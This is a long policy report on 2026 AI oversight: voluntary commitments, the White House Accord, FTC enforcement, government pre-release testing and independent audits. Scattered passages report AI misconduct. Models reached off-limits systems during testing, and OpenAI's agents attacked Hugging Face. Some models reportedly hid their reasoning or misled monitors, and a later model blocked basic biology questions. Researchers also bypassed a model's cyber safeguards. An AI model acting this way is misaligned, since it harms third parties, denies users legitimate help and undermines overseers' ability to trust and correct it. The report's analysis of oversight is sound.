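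A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches one needs extra safeguards before release, such as filters on dangerous questions and tighter security around its weights. At a higher threshold, the company may promise to stop work until its safeguards improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predate the Seoul summit, which spread the idea to companies that had nothing similar. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025.

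The frameworks gave outsiders specific commitments to check. But each company still sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite its framework. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

### The Accord's four layers

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only systems that surpass humans. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a shift away from that approach and towards companies policing themselves. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'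 Safety Accord* (2026) connects the Accord's language on hacking to a series of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models under test reached systems that were off limits.

The Accord's first layer, internal controls, monitors a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. For example, if a model in training begins probing a hospital's network, these controls should detect and block the attempt. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the alarms and blocks work and has any faults repaired. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls. All three layers report to the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

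Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm examines the results, and a committee of the board oversees the process. But the Accord has no equivalent of the common accounting standards that a listed company's auditors follow, the opinion they publish for investors, or the prison sentences that executives can face for falsifying the accounts.

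The Accord sets no common audit method, so two companies can both pass after very different examinations. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor. The signatories only promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish the findings. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for ignoring it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and companies policing themselves.

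Some important companies are missing from the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting without signing. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
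| **Companies** | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at the summit | 6 |
| **Main promise** | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | A framework with risk thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits |
| **Assigned checker** | None | None | An auditor or evaluator chosen by the company |
| **Promised publication** | Models' abilities, limits and safety tests | The framework | None |
| **Penalty** | None | None | None |

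### The first deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The Accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December its signatories agreed on some with the administration. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promise only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

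These dates improve on the September text because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so it may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. A company could also meet every deadline by signing a contract, adopting a document and holding a meeting, before anyone has shown that any of its controls work.

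The officials at that meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and then report on AI's risks and opportunities.

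The report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline, if the 120 days run from the announcement. If they run from when the Force began work, it is due about two weeks later. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported the start of work in mid-October. The administration can also extend the Force's work or hand its functions to a government agency.

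According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for it. The plan for the Force is milder. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* said it would leave industry as the main manager of risk, and its charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. In October the Force told companies that they were obliged to disclose and repair security incidents, but its statement named no penalty, as Aydogan noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). For now, the greater risk to a company that defies the Force comes from the agencies its members run, above all the FTC.

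### How well companies kept earlier promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed 76% of the time and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

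The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best where a promise suited their marketing. All 16 described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only those two showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the list. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was about 17% and eleven companies got zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.)

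A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how, since publishing every detail would help a thief. Other scores are too high. Companies that make no audio or images still got full marks for labelling them, which is worth 4 of the 30 points. If those points were excluded, a company with 11 out of 30 (37%) would fall to 7 out of 26 (27%).

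The study also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but those six may have been more careful before they signed. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the companies could point to red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but had less evidence of sharing information and reporting to the public.

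The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which reviewers judge whether companies' practices are good enough, regardless of what the companies have promised. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. None of the other five companies did better than a D. On preparation for existential risk, no company got above a D. The institute's standard is demanding, and less worried reviewers might have given higher grades. But Meta satisfied two-thirds of the 2023 indicators in the other study and still got a D-range grade from the institute, so a company can keep most of a set of modest promises and remain poorly prepared for a catastrophe.

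### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. This can make a voluntary promise enforceable by the government. Even if no statute requires a company to hire an auditor, the FTC could take action against a company that advertises audits it never commissioned.

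Most broken safety promises would be harder for the FTC to act on. Vague wording, such as a promise of "robust" controls, makes a breach difficult to prove. A company that openly abandons a plan can argue that its earlier statement was true when made. It is at greater legal risk if it quietly drops a safeguard but leaves the claim on its website. The FTC must also show that the promise mattered to buyers. A hospital choosing a supplier may care how the developer secures its model weights, but a student seeking homework help probably doesn't. A pledge made at the White House is therefore easier to enforce once the company repeats it in its sales material.

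The commission's current policy fits this theory fairly well. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them. Under this approach, a company with poor safeguards is safer from the FTC if it has promised nothing. Strictly enforcing only companies' promises would therefore encourage them to make fewer or vaguer ones.

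The usual remedy is weak. A company's first case typically ends in a consent order, in which it agrees to stop the deception, keep records and often accept outside assessments for up to 20 years. It generally pays no fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission could not use its main route to the federal courts to recover consumers' money. Large fines become possible when a company breaks an existing order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012. A seven-year delay may be tolerable for privacy, but an order issued after an engineered pandemic would be of little use.

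The FTC can also undo its orders. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the commission set aside its final order against Rytr, whose software wrote customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation.

Recent incidents have made the FTC more active. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover marketing materials and records of incidents and safeguards, which would be consistent with an effort to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before. Their suit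 could be the greater threat, because many states can seek fines for a first violation. The federal response is harder to predict because Ferguson leads the agency that would punish a company for breaking its promises and also helps run a task force that leaves risk mainly to industry.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried promises without sanctions decades earlier. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared harsh new laws. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, accidents and dealings with their neighbours. In its early years the programme did not require outside certification, and members who ignored the codes were unlikely to be expelled.

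*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report by law. Members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Membership may have improved companies' reputations and so reduced the pressure on them to clean up.

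The same two researchers estimated that the programme cut accidents by roughly two-thirds, a much better result than they found for pollution. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. If so, AI companies should be fairly good at keeping promises to prevent failures that embarrass them or drive away customers. They should be worse at keeping promises to prevent a catastrophe, which, like pollution, would mainly harm other people.

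The Accord improves on the early Responsible Care programme by including an outside auditor from the start, whereas the chemical association made outside certification compulsory only later. But the chemical industry was easier to hold to its promises, because a separate law forced every plant, member or not, to publish its emissions. Researchers used those records to expose the programme's failure. No comparable public record exists for the controls inside AI companies.

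### The case for promises

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, dismissed the Accord within a week, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The record is more mixed. The average 2023 signatory could document about half of what it had promised. That is poor for a safety system, but better than nothing if the pledges led to at least some of it.

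Voluntary commitments are also faster than legislation. The Accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while the EU's AI Act took three years to get from proposal to enactment. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, go beyond the legal minimum, and follow one approach across several countries. This flexibility is valuable while experts still disagree about how to test a model. Voluntary commitments can even outlast binding rules, as the 2023 commitments outlasted Biden's executive order.

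Voluntary commitments are most useful when they prepare the way for laws. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and SB 53 now requires large frontier developers in California to publish one and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for such companies, but they can no longer ignore their own frameworks without penalty. The Accord's commitments could also become law. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, includes many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies that have publicly accepted outside audits will find it hard to tell Congress that such audits are impossible.

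A promise can also be an excuse for not legislating, and the Accord defers codification without setting a date. Its signatories also face legal risk when they meet to write standards, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a statute could specify which forms of cooperation on safety are lawful.

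Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet each part of it. This would take little effort and would not require Congress to act. Reports on the Accord would be due on 29 March 2027. If they named each auditor, described what it had examined and summarised the faults it found, outsiders could begin to tell which signatories had kept their commitments.

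## Government testing before release

Outsiders cannot see most of the controls that companies promised under the Accord. In pre-release testing, a government body examines a model before the public can use it, which gives officials their own evidence. Britain and the United States both have institutes for this work, but neither can demand access to a model or stop its release, so both depend on companies' consent.

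### How a government tests a private model

An institute and a developer first agree on terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, since an unreleased model may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The developer then gives the institute's staff access to the model, usually remotely, so the weights stay on the company's own computers. Testers often ask for a version with some safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, they learn only that the refusal works, but they also need to know what a user could obtain by bypassing it.

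Some tests measure what the model can do by giving it hard questions or practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Other tests measure how well the safeguards hold when specialists try to trick the model into giving forbidden answers. The institute reports its findings to the developer, which can repair the faults, add filters, restrict the model to selected customers or do nothing. Normally the developer alone decides whether to release the model.

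### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's testing as voluntary but more firmly established than the American equivalent.

The US center (CAISI until recently, now CAISSI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The tasks it received in 2025 include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth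 of the British institute's.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired a former Anthropic researcher for the job and forced him out within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also running the center.

The center's testing work was still growing. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026), adding to its existing work with OpenAI and Anthropic. White House officials told it to take down the announcement while they completed an executive order on AI. In June, after President Trump signed the order, they also told the center to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing models for the government's own use. Two former officials told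 the Associated Press that by November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope the connection will bring the center more money.

### What government testers have found

The British institute still publishes, and in March 2026 it reported on the hacking ability of seven models released over the previous eighteen months. It built a simulated company network and asked each model to take it over, which required 32 steps. When every model could process the same amount of text, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Allowing ten times as much text improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker can get further by spending more.

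A month later the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6 with the larger allowance. The simulated network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

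The institute also tests safeguards by trying to break them. In December 2025 it reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They had defeated the safeguards of every system they tested, but the extra hours would put off many less skilled attackers.

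A developer could run tests like these on its own models, but not easily on a rival's unreleased model, and customers would have reason to doubt the comparison if it did. A public institute has no product to sell and can give every company the same test.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, created a separate route for testing, run mainly by security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners",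 which the government helps to choose. This early release is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than the one month that news reports often describe. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before that release would still comply. The benchmark covers only hacking, so if a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that ability alone would not make it qualify.

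A draft from May had allowed 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event and told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) likewise attributes the retreat to industry complaints about overregulation. The companies gained a shorter wait. The draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* shows by comparing the two texts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order.

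Officials had 60 days to design the details with developers. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day the White House went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Google also attended, according to another report. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything, and the White House has not said which of these companies joined the framework.

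Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, companies must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and keep a detailed log of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing this late makes the findings more relevant to the product customers will get, but leaves little time to retrain a model that turns out to be dangerous.

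The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told companies that they might include these models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds because nobody can recall published weights, so a test after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model out of circulation. The best argument for the exemption is that open models tend to be less capable than the leading closed ones, which the government will already have examined, but this argument weakens as open models catch up.

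### A secret rulebook

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided to share the framework only with companies in the process, leaving other developers, researchers and allied governments to guess what it contained. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

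The government can reasonably keep the test questions secret. Attackers would learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry the government, and developers could train their models to do well, or badly, on it. But these risks don't justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made the same distinction to Mitchell. Sam Hammond, another policy analyst, filed a public-records request for the text.

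Small developers also have a commercial worry. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that hasn't seen the terms of a review can't prepare for it. A fellow at the AI Now Institute points out in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good.

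A further weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide. These centres already handle classified work and take no money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The benchmark itself would remain secret under both proposals.

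### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic released the model worldwide on 9 June, with safeguards against some questions about hacking and biology. Researchers at Amazon then got it to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5.

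*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department relied on export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The ban extended to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. In a statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that it had to switch off both models for everyone to comply, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

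Anthropic considered the flaw narrow, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* records, and argued that other companies' models could produce the same information. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some users then complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. (Amazon had an interest in the affair, and so perhaps did the publisher of *Fable's Return and Fallout*, whose founder sits on Amazon's board.)

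The government could evidently stop a model, and it did so ten days after an order that disclaimed any power to license one. But the warning came from a private company after the launch, and the government used a trade rule designed for other purposes. The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant for the next company, OpenAI, which worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls that preview "government-mandated".

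Companies that stay outside the framework face no formal penalty, but Levi and colleagues warn that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. For a company that sells to the government, this could be a stronger reason to take part than concern for its reputation.

### What testing can miss

Companies that give testers access voluntarily can withdraw it at any time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that neither company would give the British institute its new models. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute had the larger budget and stronger public record of the two government testers, but these gave it no right to see the next model.

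Thirty days is also short for some of the most useful tests. A trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work has to recruit people, train them and watch them work, which can take months. Even computer-based tests are slow to interpret when a model acts as an agent. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find serious mistakes it made along the way, they have to examine every step it took.

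The model may also conceal what it can do. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests, which is a problem for every evaluator, but more so for one with a few weeks and limited access. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that employees of the two companies told Axios in November that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The employees were anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is right, a good result in a short government test is weak evidence of safety, though a bad result is still informative, because a model that has broken into a network has shown that it can.

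### Whether testing should be mandatory

The strongest argument for mandatory testing is competition. As in the earlier example of two developers, one that waits 30 days falls behind unless its rivals have to wait too. A binding rule would also have stopped developers from refusing the British institute, and it would cover careless developers, who are the least likely to volunteer.

By the earlier calculation of when a delay is worthwhile, a small reduction in risk would justify the wait for testing. A 30-day delay is justified if testing lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 22,000, and a 90-day delay if it lowers the chance by about 1 in 7,300. If AI would also save lives on the scale assumed earlier, the required reductions are ten times larger. Testing justifies the delay only if someone acts on the results.

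The Biden administration set some precedent for compulsion when it used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interests of national defence, to require developers to share their safety test results, as *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (Boak, 2024) describes. Trump's repeal of Biden's order shows how easily a duty created by executive order can be removed. In 2025 Anthropic, itself a developer, told the government that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Requiring companies to run tests is much milder than requiring them to get the government's approval, though.

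Opponents have good arguments against approval. Sacks and other advisers warned that zealous testing would slow deployment, whichever agency ran it. There is no agreed pass mark for a frontier model, so officials would have wide discretion and might use it against companies they dislike. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports an interview in which Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute raised this danger about the NSA's role in the voluntary scheme. He was thinking of Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Approval could also entrench the largest companies, which can afford staff with security clearances and already know the officials.

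These objections apply much less to a duty to provide access. Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models, including open-weight ones, for a fixed period. Developers could release the models afterwards unless officials showed a specific and serious danger, and a court could review any decision to block a release. Officials would have to justify a ban, which the Commerce Department did not do in its letter about Fable 5. Companies could not avoid scrutiny by declining an invitation.

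Such a law would require a much larger testing agency. If developers submitted ten models a year, the US center's present budget would allow $1 million to test each one, while a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Unless the center received more money, companies would wait in line for tests too shallow to find much.

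## Independent audits and evaluations

Private organisations also examine frontier AI, and some get more access to a company than government testers do. Most work by invitation, so the company decides who examines it, what they see and sometimes what they publish. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028, but the developers will still hire the auditors.

### Testing a model and checking a company

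An independent evaluator tests a model, while an independent auditor checks whether a developer's controls exist and work. Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks anyone who tries to use its model to design a pathogen. An evaluator would pose as such a user and see whether the model helped. An auditor would ask who receives the alert when the filter blocks someone, take a sample of last month's alerts, and check whether anyone closed the accounts. The filter could pass the evaluator's test even if nobody at the company read the alerts.

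*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would also examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. An audit limited to released products could miss incidents like the 2026 break-ins by AI agents during testing.

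### From scope to remedy

The auditor and the developer first agree on which claims and risks the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues would include misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when problems emerge, because a developer could otherwise steer the audit towards the controls it knows are good.

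How much an auditor can learn depends on access. An auditor who has access only to outputs sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer does. A good result is then only weak evidence of safety, as with government tests. Internal documents, such as test results and incident logs, show what the company already knew, and staff can explain what nobody wrote down, including which tests they distrust. Access to the model's internals lets an auditor study the computations behind an answer or retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities. Many auditors also want the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

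The auditor then repeats the company's tests or designs new ones. Results depend heavily on what OpenAI calls the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and helps it recover from mistakes. A model that fails a hacking test without tools may pass with them, so a report should describe the harness. Time also limits audits. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

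Audit findings should state how confident the auditor is and under what conditions the findings hold. A new version of the model can make findings misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

Before a review is published, the developer has a right of reply to correct factual errors. In a pilot review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, METR (2025) obtained more evidence through such exchanges, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. But a developer can also use these exchanges to bargain over the conclusions. Publishing the original review beside the revised one lets readers see what changed.

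The board may see the full report, but the public usually gets a summary or a redacted version. For now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. A private auditor also cannot order a developer to fix faults, so it depends on a board, customer, insurer or regulator to act on the report.

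### The evaluators and their funders

METR, the nonprofit that counted the companies' safety frameworks, is the most prominent outside evaluator. It takes money from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but not from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Among other nonprofits, Transluce studies model behaviour such as deception, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers.

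Commercial evaluators often have closer ties to the industry. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of models. Faculty, which is working with Anthropic on evaluations, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture therefore has a lot to lose if Faculty's findings embarrass Anthropic, though Faculty may still do excellent work.

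Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote independent audits. When AVERI launched, The Decoder reported that the nonprofit had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Its donors included employees of leading AI developers and a company that insures AI.

Small organisations can also be easier to break into than the companies they examine. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A developer can still reasonably refuse to send its model weights to such a group because of the risk of theft, but that risk is a weaker reason to refuse the group access on the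 developer's own premises.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. In one section, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The fear is that a model able to do research on its own could rapidly produce new weapons or more powerful AI. METR (2026) published a review of that section in May.

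Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating it completely.

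METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not support that claim. METR relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Simply passing the report would have hidden the poor quality of Anthropic's argument. But the review came about three months after the release and relied partly on nothing terrible having happened since, which is evidence nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

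Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also used evidence from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages Anthropic had redacted from a public report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections.

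METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the danger from AI agents working inside their companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, on its equipment and alongside its staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that OpenAI would do the same.

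In October Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is the only outside evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

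On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests is due to start in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms.

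| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Roughly that of the company's risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| **Staff** | Employees can share information as with a colleague | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
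| **Publication** | No company veto | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to cut most of its evidence. The restriction on internal-only models is worse, because if Transluce discovered that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. However, Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level".

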